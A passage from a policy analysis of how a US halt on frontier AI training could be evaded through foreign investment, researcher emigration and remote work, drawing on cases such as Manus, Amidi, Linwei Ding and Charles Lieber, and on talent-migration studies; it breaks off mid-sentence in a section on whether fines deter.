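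A halt order that bound only Americans would be less provocative, but the European Union could still forbid compliance with it by adding it to the list of measures under the EU's 1996 law against foreign sanctions. That law covers people working professionally in the EU as well as European companies. An American engineer who quit the Paris lab because of the order could then, in theory, be breaking European law.

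The order could also damage the controls on China. If Washington cut Mistral off from American money and staff, it would reduce the value of ASML's investment in the lab while still relying on the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China. The Emirates could respond by buying more Chinese chips or inviting more Chinese labs.

Supporters of a halt would answer that the United States would already have stopped its own most valuable companies from training new models, and that this sacrifice would be pointless if American investors could finance the same work in France. They would also argue that allies might take the warning about danger more seriously if the United States applied the halt to its own citizens everywhere. Opponents would say that France is more likely to agree to a shared limit if the United States asks before it starts pulling Americans out of French companies.

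Current law provides little help with those negotiations. The COINS Act directs Treasury to encourage allies to adopt similar investment controls, but the U.S. Code limits this to "the exclusive purpose" of keeping restricted technology from countries like China. The president would have to ask allies to limit their own labs, which is quite a different request.

The president could make the request easier to accept by exempting any country that adopted a comparable halt. If France did so, its own law would stop the Paris lab, and the US would not need a separate ban on Americans there. The president could also delay the order's effective date by several months to give France time to decide. But the California fund could complete its investment in those months, and the lab could spend the money before the order took effect.

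## Researcher migration

If a president forbade US persons to work for foreign AI labs, many researchers could escape the order by leaving the country. Foreign nationals on visas usually stop being US persons when they leave. Green-card holders can give up permanent residence by filing a free form, and citizens can renounce their citizenship for $450, though that is a much greater personal sacrifice. The order would barely affect DeepSeek, China's best-known lab, because about 70% of its researchers whose careers are on record have never had an American affiliation.

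### How people stop being US persons

An engineer who loses a job while on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find another employer, switch to another status or leave. A halt would start the 60 days for engineers at several labs in the same week, just as those labs stopped hiring. Those who ran out of time would have to leave, and a US-person rule would no longer cover them. Letting them stay is the simplest way to keep them covered, so a halt law could extend the 60 days to a year or two.

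Permanent residents have to do slightly more. The *Form I-407 Instructions* (2021) from USCIS, the US immigration agency, describe a "simple procedure" for giving up a green card while abroad or at a port of entry. An earlier USCIS notice says that filing is free and that the agency passes filers' names to the tax authorities. An engineer with a green card could therefore fly to Paris, file the form and start work without being covered by the order. The engineer would lose the right to live in the United States, which might matter a good deal to someone with a house and children there.

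Citizens have the hardest route. The State Department's *Relinquishing U.S. Nationality Abroad* sets out the steps:

1. Read the department's information on what losing nationality means.
2. Attend two interviews with a US consular officer abroad, at least one of them in person.
3. Complete the forms and take an oath of renunciation in person.
4. Wait while officials in Washington check that the decision was voluntary and intentional.

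The State Department cut the fee for renouncing US citizenship from $2,350 to $450 on 13 April 2026. In its *Schedule of Fees for Consular Services* (2026), the department said it wanted to lower the cost for people who decide to renounce, many of whom complain about US taxes on Americans abroad. It rejected a request to allow renunciation by video.

According to the State Department's oath form (2017), a renunciation takes effect only if the department approves it, but the loss of citizenship then dates from the oath. An engineer who took the oath on 1 March and joined the Paris lab the next day would probably be safe if approval came in September. If the department refused, the engineer would have spent six months violating the order. Renouncing also doesn't prevent prosecution for anything done while still a citizen.

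The fee for renouncing US citizenship is minor compared with the other consequences. An American with no other nationality could become stateless, which can make it difficult to travel, work or rent a home. France normally requires five years of residence before naturalization, so such a person couldn't quickly replace a US passport with a French one. Renunciation is therefore a realistic short-term option mainly for people who already have a second nationality. It is almost always irrevocable, and former citizens need a visa or a visa waiver to visit the United States. US law bars people who renounced to avoid taxes from returning, but has no similar bar for those who renounced to join an AI lab.

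Well-paid researchers may also owe an exit tax. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8854* (2025), the tax applies to people who are worth $2 million or more, whose federal income tax averaged more than $206,000 over the previous five years, or who can't certify that they complied with the tax rules. It also applies to green-card holders who meet one of those tests and had permanent residence in at least eight of the last 15 tax years. The income-tax threshold for 2026 is $211,000, according to Protax Consulting's *IRS releases tax inflation adjustments for tax year 2026*.

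The exit tax treats most property as if the person had sold it the day before leaving. Suppose an engineer paid $200,000 for shares in an American lab that are now worth $5 million. The gain is $4.8 million, and the 2026 rules exclude the first $910,000 of it. At the 20% federal rate on long-term gains, the engineer would owe about $780,000 without having sold anything. That could be a serious obstacle if the shares are hard to sell, although the IRS lets people defer payment if they provide security and pay interest. But a citizen who stayed would eventually owe tax on the same gain, so the exit tax mostly makes the tax due sooner. If a halt lowered the value of the lab's shares, it would also lower the tax on leaving.

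Congress could try to close all these exits by applying a halt law to anyone who was a US person on the day the halt began. That would work reasonably well against a former citizen who still had property in California. It would be much harder to justify against an Indian citizen now living in Canada, because the United States could not base jurisdiction on either territory or nationality. Contracts would be a better basis. Labs could require staff to accept limits on later work before giving them access to the most sensitive methods, much as intelligence agencies require employees to promise lifelong secrecy.

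### Whether the government could stop people from leaving

The Constitution gives Americans some protection against travel bans. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the right to travel is part of the liberty the Fifth Amendment protects, and that the State Department couldn't refuse passports to suspected communists without clearer authority from Congress. Six years later, in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State*, the Court struck down a law that denied passports to members of communist organizations, finding it too broad because it applied regardless of why they were traveling.

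The government has more power over an individual whose conduct abroad would be dangerous. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, had campaigned abroad to expose the agency's staff. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke his passport because of the damage to national security. By this reasoning, officials might be able to revoke the passport of an engineer who was about to start a dangerous training run in Paris. A rule that barred everyone who knew how to train a large model from traveling abroad would look much more like the one in *Aptheker*. Revoking a passport also would not stop an engineer who was already in Paris from working there.

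Foreign nationals have less protection. Immigration rules from the early Cold War, which have not been repealed, let officials stop a foreigner from leaving if an enemy or potential enemy could use the person's scientific training against US military operations. The rules might apply to a researcher leaving for China, but probably not to one leaving for France.

The best-known person the United States stopped from leaving was Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. Qian had applied for US citizenship, but the government withdrew his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. When he decided to leave, officials stopped him and kept him under close restrictions for five years. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile program. The delay may have made some of his knowledge out of date, but the government's suspicion seems to have driven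 away a scientist who had planned to stay.

### What a departing engineer can take

Deemed-export rules, trade-secret law and non-compete clauses each restrict part of what a researcher can do after leaving a lab. Even together, they leave a skilled engineer free to use most of the expertise a new employer would hire them for.

Under the deemed-export rules, if an American lab would need a license to send a technology to China, it also needs one to show that technology to a Chinese engineer in its California office. The rules exempt green-card holders and cover only technology that is on the control list or meant for a restricted use. Most methods for training language models are neither. An engineer who learned controlled technology under a license would still need permission to pass it on abroad, but officials could rarely tell whether the engineer had shared it in a conversation in a Shanghai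 office.

BIS could add training methods to its control list, but this would affect American labs before any researchers left. Many of their researchers come from China, and the labs would need licenses for those without green cards or have to keep them away from the main work. In normal times, that might harm the labs more than it helped national security. During a halt, the harm would be smaller because there would be no large training runs to keep people away from.

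Trade-secret law protects files better than knowledge people remember. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. Prosecutors had a record of the uploads, but they would have had far less evidence if he had relied on his memory of the main design choices.

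An employer suing under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 can't get a court order barring someone from a job merely because of what that person knows. The employer needs evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret. Because a lab owns its secrets, trade-secret law also would not stop a halted American company from licensing its training methods to a lab in Paris, which it might well want to do if it could no longer use them at home.

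A non-compete clause would be more useful, since it temporarily forbids the new job itself. But California, where most of the leading American labs are based, has long refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees. A law that took effect there in 2024 extended this to clauses signed in other states. Britain enforces reasonable ones, and Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some London staff not to work for competitors for up to a year. Congress could override California's law during a halt, but prohibiting the foreign work directly would probably be simpler.

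### Where leading researchers work

No public count shows how many researchers at American frontier labs are foreign nationals. The nearest evidence comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, produced by MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It covered researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a rough guide to origin, so its data can't be used to distinguish a Chinese citizen on a visa from someone who became American years ago.

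Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report its main results:

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Worked or studied at a US institution | 59% | 42% |
| Worked or studied at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |

US institutions came to rely more on graduates of Chinese universities even as their own share of top researchers fell. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 27% of the top researchers at US institutions in 2019 had taken their first degree in China, and the share was 38% in 2022.

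Most of these researchers have stayed in the United States. Through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned AI doctorates there remained for at least five years, according to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*. Sheehan and Zhuang, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had earned their first degree in China and were then at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

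That record doesn't mean they would stay through a halt. From 2019 to 2025 the United States was the best place to train large models, and a halt would remove that advantage. But only 41 of the 87 worked for companies. Another 40 were professors, and most of them could continue much as before because few universities train models near the frontier.

The few who leave can matter a lot. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, including Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin, and two became leaders at large technology firms. If an American halt had driven out one more person like Yang, the retention rate would have fallen by only a percentage point, but China might have gained another frontier lab.

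More recently, Chinese companies have hired people with experience at American frontier labs. Wu Yonghui, who had worked at Google for about 17 years, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic research on its models. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which named Yao its chief AI scientist in December 2025. A halt would most need to keep this kind of experience in place, because it includes the failures and practical choices that labs don't publish.

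### How much of DeepSeek's team US rules could cover

The best evidence on a Chinese team comes from two studies of the people named on DeepSeek's papers. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, examined the first five papers and found career records for 201 researchers. According to the Hoover Institution, 171 of them were then at Chinese institutions and 15 had an employer in the United States. Zegart and Johnston found that 24% had ever had ties to the United States, and that 63% of those had spent one year there.

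A June 2026 Hoover Institution update added two newer papers, raising the number of authors to 356. It found affiliations for 271 of them. Of those, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 46 had affiliations outside China but never in the United States. The remaining 80 had at least one American affiliation, so about 70% of the 271 had none.

Most of DeepSeek's researchers had no recorded time in the United States, but the exact share is uncertain because 85 authors' careers are unknown. The share without an American affiliation would be 54% if all 85 had been in the United States at some point, and 78% if none had.

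A past American affiliation doesn't make someone a US person. Most of the 80 now work in China, and a US-person rule would cover only those who had kept a green card or become citizens. Such a rule could therefore likely affect only a very small share of DeepSeek's current staff. The 80 are on average the most cited people in the group, so what they learned at American universities probably helped DeepSeek, but the US government can't take that knowledge back.

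Hoover reports that about 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, while Carnegie found that only 10% of its researchers did. The figures differ largely because the two studies followed different groups. Carnegie began with people who were in the United States and looked for those who had left. Hoover began with people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, which seldom include researchers who moved to California and stayed there. Carnegie's figure is the better guide to how likely a researcher in the United States is to leave.

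DeepSeek may not be typical, since it is known for hiring young graduates of Chinese universities. But much of China's elite AI workforce developed after ChatGPT appeared, mainly inside Chinese companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). US-person rules would therefore have little direct effect on Chinese labs' existing teams, but they could do more to stop experienced people in the United States from joining them.

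### Would a halt drive researchers abroad?

Opponents of a halt often predict that the best researchers would leave. The closest American test began on 9 August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Scientists could use federal grants only for work on cell lines that already existed, but they could still study newer lines with private or state money.

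Some researchers did leave. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell biologist in San Francisco, moved to Cambridge in England in 2001, partly because of uncertainty over American policy. To find out how common such moves might become, Aaron Levine surveyed American biomedical scientists and reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2006 that stem-cell researchers were more likely than colleagues in other fields to have received job offers from abroad. But the offers don't show how many researchers moved, and stem-cell scientists may have received more of them because their field was growing quickly rather than because of American policy.

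In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured research output instead. They compared how American and foreign scientists built on earlier discoveries, in stem-cell research and in a comparable field, before and after the policy. American output in embryonic stem-cell research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it then narrowed. Scientists at elite American universities, and Americans working with foreign partners, drove the recovery.

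These results suggest that emigration is only one of several ways researchers adapt to a restriction. Many stayed where they were and found other funding or a foreign collaborator. California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, which gave scientists a reason to move to California rather than to Singapore.

A halt would leave researchers fewer ways to adapt than the stem-cell restrictions did. It would ban the work itself, so a researcher couldn't avoid it by finding a private donor or moving to another state. Collaboration between researchers in the US and foreign partners helped stem-cell research recover, but a US-person rule would prohibit it. Emigrating might be the only option for someone determined to train frontier models, so the pressure to leave would probably be greater than the stem-cell case suggests.

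The need for hardware would make it harder for AI researchers to emigrate. An engineer who specializes in training runs on tens of thousands of chips needs an employer that has them, and few foreign labs do, whereas a biologist could set up a stem-cell laboratory in Cambridge with a modest grant. A shortage of suitable jobs abroad would probably limit emigration more than a shortage of people willing to go, at least until foreign labs had built more data centers. Researchers could also stay in the United States and work on smaller models, products or safety.

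Nationality would probably affect who left. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva, 2016) looked at top tax rates and found that when the most successful inventors kept 1% more of each additional dollar they earned, the number of foreign ones in a country rose by about 1%, but the number of native ones rose by only about 0.03%. Losing one's main line of work in a halt is a much bigger shock than a tax change, but foreign researchers would plausibly still be quicker to leave than Americans. Unlike Americans, they would no longer be covered by a US-person rule once they left.

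### Paying researchers to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research in their own countries. A similar center opened in Kyiv.

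In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether such help reduced the danger, using a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so.

This is encouraging evidence for paying people to stay, but the survey asked about a hypothetical job, and the scientists who won grants may have differed from the rest, perhaps because they were already better connected in the West and less tempted by North Korea.

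Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017) makes a cleaner comparison. Shortly after the Soviet Union collapsed, a foundation financed by George Soros gave $500 each to more than 28,000 scientists who had published enough papers in leading journals. Ganguli compared scientists who barely met that requirement with those who barely missed it. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so the grants probably caused the later differences between them. The grants more than doubled the number of papers these scientists published and made them more likely to remain in science.

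The grants had such a large effect because Soviet salaries had become almost worthless, and $500 was a great deal of money in Moscow in 1993. A frontier engineer in San Francisco may already have several million dollars and would hardly notice an equivalent grant. Offering 2,000 engineers $1 million a year each to stay out of frontier training would cost the government $2 billion a year, less than 1% of what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised in the first five months of 2026. That might persuade most of them, but not the few stars to whom Meta reportedly offered packages worth $100 million or more in 2025.

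A payment program would also have to choose the right people. In 2007 GAO examined a related Department of Energy program that had paid scientists at former Soviet institutes. More than half of the scientists in the projects it reviewed had never claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction, and some institutes used the program to attract younger staff. An AI program could have the same problem if it were open to anyone with a machine-learning degree. The halted labs' records of who had worked on large training runs would help identify the right people, though the labs might try to protect employees they favored.

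Interesting work may matter to researchers as much as the money. The Moscow center paid for research projects, which let scientists keep their colleagues and their sense of purpose. The nearest equivalent during a halt would be well-funded work on testing and controlling existing models. This would keep experienced teams together, so they could restart quickly if the halt ended, which would please supporters of a temporary pause but seem dangerous to those who wanted a permanent ban.

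Payments have a clear advantage over a ban on foreign work because they can influence engineers regardless of legal status, whether they are Indians in Toronto or Americans in Paris. But such a program depends on the host government's goodwill and can end without it. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the center, which later moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. The US government would not have that problem if the engineers stayed in the United States.

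### Visa policy and recruitment

American policy has been pushing some researchers away for years. Sheehan and Zhuang describe student-visa restrictions from 2018, long renewal delays, and prosecutions of Chinese researchers that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on many new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for one year. The charge mostly discourages new arrivals and doesn't directly push out people who already have jobs in the United States.

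The effect on new arrivals could still help foreign labs, because researchers who never move to the United States don't become US persons. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of China's best researchers now stay in China from the start, although they caution that the data are limited. If this continues, a US-person rule will cover a smaller share of the world's researchers each year.

China also recruits scientists from abroad. Its Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered them money and research posts. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming was offering bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates, which doesn't require sponsorship by an employer.

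In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang evaluated the Thousand Talents branch for younger scientists. They found that it had attracted strong researchers but generally not the very best. After returning to China, these researchers published more than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had bigger teams and more funding. AI engineers whose American labs had stopped training models might also become more productive if they moved to China, since an employer there could offer them a working computing cluster as well as a bonus.

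### China's limits on its own researchers

Beijing has made it harder for its researchers to leave. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long imposed similar limits on executives of state companies and on scientists in sensitive fields. The Manus deal had added to officials' worries about losing talent.

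By September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), which recounts another Bloomberg report. This wasn't a complete travel ban, and it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the restricted list. According to InternetUA's summary, Beijing plans to lengthen the list over time.

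Reports of these limits came from unnamed sources, but China has also published formal rules that support them. New border regulations, which took effect on 15 September 2026, let officials stop a citizen from leaving if the person has violated technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Separate outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July, restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* explains.

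In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public. If the ministry adopts it, engineers will face more export rules, and officials will have more grounds to impose exit bans on them.

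China's approach is much harsher than anything American courts would be likely to accept. It can restrict a researcher who has done nothing wrong and only wants to attend a conference. It may also help a US halt by accident. A Chinese engineer in San Francisco thinking of joining a Beijing lab has to consider that returning might mean giving up foreign travel, perhaps for the whole family. Bloomberg's report suggested that ambitious researchers may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Engineers who have already left might prefer a job in Paris or Toronto, where no such rule would stop them from moving again.

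## Detection and enforcement gaps

Treasury issued the outbound program's first penalty in October 2026, 21 months after the rule took effect, fining an investor $200,000 over an investment of about $92,000. The program's best-known test, a $75 million funding round for the AI start-up Manus, has produced no public decision from Treasury. Treasury found out about both deals without help from the investors. It would find a deliberately hidden investment harder to detect, and BIS would find it harder still to detect an engineer's private work for a foreign lab.

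### The Manus case

The start-up Butterfly Effect began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. A month later, the California venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million round that valued the company at about $500 million. Foreign Investment Watch reported that Tencent and HSG had already invested and that Treasury had contacted Benchmark about its investment. By June, lawyers were discussing the inquiry openly, including in Proskauer's *Treasury's Latest Moves* (2025).

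Benchmark's lawyers reportedly approved the investment in advance, arguing that Manus built its product on other companies' models instead of developing its own, and that its parent company was in the Cayman Islands, not China.

The first argument is serious. Manus ran partly on Claude, made by the American lab Anthropic, and partly on versions of Alibaba's Qwen that it had adapted. If neither model's training compute counted as Manus's own, Benchmark probably had nothing to report. If adapting Qwen counted as development, and Manus used the largest open version of Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters, 18 trillion training tokens), the deal was legal but reportable, because training that model took about 7.8 × 10^24 operations. If Claude's compute counted too, the total could have passed 10^25, and the rule would have banned the deal.

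The argument about the Cayman parent looks weaker. At a $500 million valuation, the new investors' $75 million would have bought about 15% of the company. If Chinese citizens and companies still held at least half, the parent counted as Chinese regardless of where it was registered. It would also have been covered if a Chinese subsidiary that did listed work accounted for most of the group's spending, which is plausible for a company with offices in Beijing and Wuhan.

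In the summer of 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way for Manus's parent company to get around US investment restrictions. The move could have made later American investments easier, but it couldn't change whether the April purchase had been legal. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury struggled to justify its review because Manus had already moved its legal home to Singapore. According to news accounts, the move came after the review began. If so, it can't have been the original obstacle.

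Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times its value in the Benchmark round. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. The outbound rule has an exception for buying out Chinese owners, so Meta could reasonably argue that the rule allowed the purchase.

Chinese authorities began investigating almost at once, and in April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission ordered Meta to reverse the deal on national security grounds. Meta maintained that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August Manus told some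 users that it would delete data they had created since the sale.

Manus is independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Its ownership was still unsettled in September, and China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions that could make Tencent the largest shareholder. Washington had worried about Manus because Americans were funding it, and the company may now end up with more Chinese ownership than before.

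None of this settled what US law required of Benchmark. Treasury has announced no finding, and no court has ruled. In October 2026 Treasury issued what it called the program's first civil penalty, so Benchmark can't have paid one before then. Treasury may have accepted the lawyers' reading, dropped the matter for lack of evidence or kept the inquiry open. Its October proposal would cover a company like Manus in future but wouldn't apply to the 2025 deal.

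### How the agencies learn of a breach

Treasury issued its first penalty under the Outbound Investment Security Program to Amidi, LLC, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center, fining it $200,000. On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not notify Treasury of the investment, as it was required to do. Treasury found the deal through its regular compliance and market monitoring, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026).

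The case suggests that Treasury is looking at very small deals. The fine came nearly 18 months after the investment. That delay matters little if the purpose is to teach investors to file their paperwork, but a lab could spend the money and finish a training run well before a fine arrived.

US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) lists the department's sources as other agencies, public information, tips and the people who file notices. Treasury can also issue subpoenas. BIS has some of the same sources, but they're much better at revealing a shipment or an investment than a job:

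| Source | An investment in a foreign lab | An American's work for a foreign lab |
|---|---|---|
| Required filings | A notice, if the deal is reportable | A license application, if the work is restricted |
| Public records | Deal databases, company registers, press releases | Author lists, online profiles, conference programs |
| Bank records | A large transfer to the company or fund | Salary or consulting fees, often through another firm |
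| Tips | Rival investors, former employees | Colleagues, former employers |
| Voluntary disclosure | A fund's lawyers find a mistake | An engineer admits to restricted work |

Notices help Treasury find legal deals, but an investor who knows that a deal is banned won't send one. Treasury says the filers include venture firms, investment banks, asset managers and individual entrepreneurs, so officials can compare the notices with deal databases and ask why one investor in a round reported it and another didn't.

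Bank records are most useful once investigators have a name. A $5 million transfer to a Cayman company looks much like any other venture investment, and a bank cannot easily tell how much computing power the company's subsidiary used. Americans must report their foreign bank accounts to Treasury if the accounts together hold more than $10,000, which could help identify an engineer paid in Shanghai. Tax returns would show the salary, but privacy law limits how investigators can use them.

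The government encourages violators to report themselves by treating them more leniently when they do. In June 2026 the Justice Department declined to prosecute an export-control case after the company disclosed it, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The year before, it did the same for White Deer, a private equity firm that reported sanctions violations by a company it had bought, as O'Melveny describes. Under Treasury's guidance, a disclosure generally doesn't earn this credit if someone else has already told the government. A disclosure by a whistleblower acting without senior managers' authorization doesn't count either. A fund whose employee might report a violation therefore has a good reason to disclose it first.

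### Staff, budgets and penalties

Treasury asked for only a small part of the $150 million that the COINS Act provides for. Covington (2025) describes that sum as an appropriation, while Mayer Brown calls it an authorization, which would only permit Congress to provide the money later. Covington also notes that the act lets Treasury and Commerce hire directly, which should help them fill technical jobs faster. Treasury doesn't appear to publish a separate count of the people who enforce the outbound rule.

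Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2024 to run the entire export-control system. The agency had only around a dozen officers posted abroad, and their main job was to check where goods had gone, not to find out who worked on a lab's research team.

BIS's prominent chip cases have also concerned goods, software and technical data. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS fined the German engineering company Exyte $1.5 million in January 2026 after its Shanghai affiliate admitted causing an illegal transfer of about $2.8 million worth of semiconductor-related items. None of the well-known cases involved punishing an American merely for taking a job at a Chinese AI lab, though BIS may have brought smaller cases over US persons' support for other restricted activities.

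In June 2025, Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, fined the San Francisco venture firm GVA Capital $215,988,868, about $2 million of it for failing to answer a subpoena for 28 months and the rest for managing investments for a sanctioned Russian oligarch. The fine was more than four times the total of all penalties OFAC imposed in 2024, by Mondaq's figures. The outbound rule has used the same penalty statute, so the difference between this fine and Amidi's $200,000 comes more from the facts and the size of the deals than from the law.

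Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, told Wiseman and Tang that the new outbound rules would presumably be "more enforcement-minded". Whether they are will depend on staff as well as on the rules, because even under a flat ban, investigators would have to find the investors who violate it.

### Offshore parents

Whether the outbound rule covers an offshore parent depends on its owners and finances, so an investigator would need the shareholder register and the group's accounts. Neither is usually public in the Cayman Islands, but an American investor generally gets a list of shareholders before investing, so Treasury can often subpoena the evidence from the investor in the United States.

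A careful founder could give shares to a foreign friend who secretly votes them as instructed, or move spending between subsidiaries until the Chinese share of it fell to 49%. Because the share register would list only the friend's name, investigators would need a side agreement, messages about how to vote or testimony from someone involved. The proposed test of who can direct management would make such evidence more useful, because officials wouldn't also have to show that Chinese owners held half the shares.

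### Foreign funds with American partners

Amidi was responsible for its Chinese fund's deal because it controlled the fund. If no American controls a foreign fund, its US partners only have to stay out of banned deals. Minutes that record a recusal are easy to produce, and the partner may have recommended the deal privately beforehand. To prove a violation, Treasury would need emails, phone messages or a colleague's account showing that the partner had used their authority to get the deal approved. A share of the profits would suggest a motive but wouldn't prove that the partner directed the deal.

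If an American has put a large sum into a foreign fund as a limited partner, an investigator would ask for the contract that keeps that money out of banned deals, then check the fund's records to see whose money paid for each deal. A small fund may not keep records detailed enough to show this.

### Sequoia and HongShan

Sequoia announced in June 2023 that it would split its American, Chinese and Indian businesses into separate firms, which would stop sharing profits by the end of that year. The Chinese firm took the name HongShan (HSG). The outbound rule doesn't generally restrict HSG, as long as no American controls it or directs deals that the rule would bar an American from making.

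American money could still reach Chinese labs because the outbound investment rule exempts money that an investor committed before January 2025, even if the fund asks for it years later. Sequoia's Chinese arm, now called HSG, raised about $9 billion in 2022, with American institutions among its backers. An American university could send HSG money in 2027 under a contract it signed in 2022, and HSG could put that money into a Beijing lab.

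To show that a split was false, investigators would need evidence of continuing control, such as a hidden right to profits or American partners approving Chinese deals. Old friendships and occasional shared advice wouldn't be enough. The separation of Sequoia and HSG was probably real in most of the ways the rule recognizes, so the problem is more a gap in the rule's coverage than evasion. A halt order could close that gap by ending the exemption for old commitments, though American investors might then breach their contracts with the fund.

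### Loans and service contracts

An American who can't buy shares in a foreign AI lab might lend it money instead, since the outbound rule covers only loans that give the lender rights like an owner's. A fund could, for example, lend $50 million at normal interest and sign a separate "consulting" contract that pays it 5% of the lab's revenue. Treasury could argue that the two contracts together were disguised ownership, and the rule separately forbids transactions meant to evade it.

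The loan agreement alone might look innocent, so the investigator would need both contracts and some proof that the parties had designed them together. Evidence of actual payments would also help, because a fee that rose with sales while nobody did any consulting would be hard to defend as a consulting fee.

Genuine service contracts, such as the hosting deals that Moonshot discussed with American cloud companies, are a bigger gap because there is no breach to detect unless they violate export controls.

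### Remote consulting

An engineer in Texas can advise a Shanghai lab by video call two evenings a week. Section 744.6 of the EAR usually allows this if the lab's models are commercial, but an order under IEEPA could ban it during a halt.

An investigator would then have to prove that the advice was for a covered training run and that the engineer knew it. Payment records might show $20,000 a month from a Singapore consulting company, with no mention of Shanghai. Call logs would show contact but not what anyone discussed. The best evidence would probably be the engineer's changes to the lab's code or messages about a failing run, and most of those would be on computers in China.

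Employers have been fooled about who does remote work for them. In 2025 a federal judge sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans get remote technology jobs at more than 300 US companies by posing as Americans. Those companies paid the workers and could inspect their own systems. BIS would have neither advantage in identifying an American who worked for a foreign lab under another name.

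### Undisclosed second jobs

A researcher at an American lab might secretly hold a second job at a foreign one. The second job can violate an employment contract, and taking files there can be theft of trade secrets, as in Linwei Ding's case. Federal law doesn't otherwise forbid most such jobs, so prosecutors have often charged people with lying about them.

Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a paid arrangement with Wuhan University of Technology. In 2021 a jury convicted him of making false statements to federal investigators and of tax offenses, including failing to report a Chinese bank account. The judge sentenced him to six months of home confinement and no further time in prison. In 2025 he legally took a full-time post in Shenzhen.

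Prosecutors could prove the case against Lieber because he had a duty to disclose the income and had answered investigators' questions falsely. A halt should therefore require engineers from frontier labs to report any foreign AI work. An investigator would then need to prove only that an engineer had taken a foreign job and not reported it, using a contract or a few payments, and would not have to reconstruct what the engineer had taught the foreign lab.

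### When a fine deters

The maximum civil penalty under the outbound rule is usually twice the investment. Call the investment I and the investor's expected gain from breaking the rule G. If p is the chance of being penalized, the expected fine is p × 2I. It exceeds the gain when:

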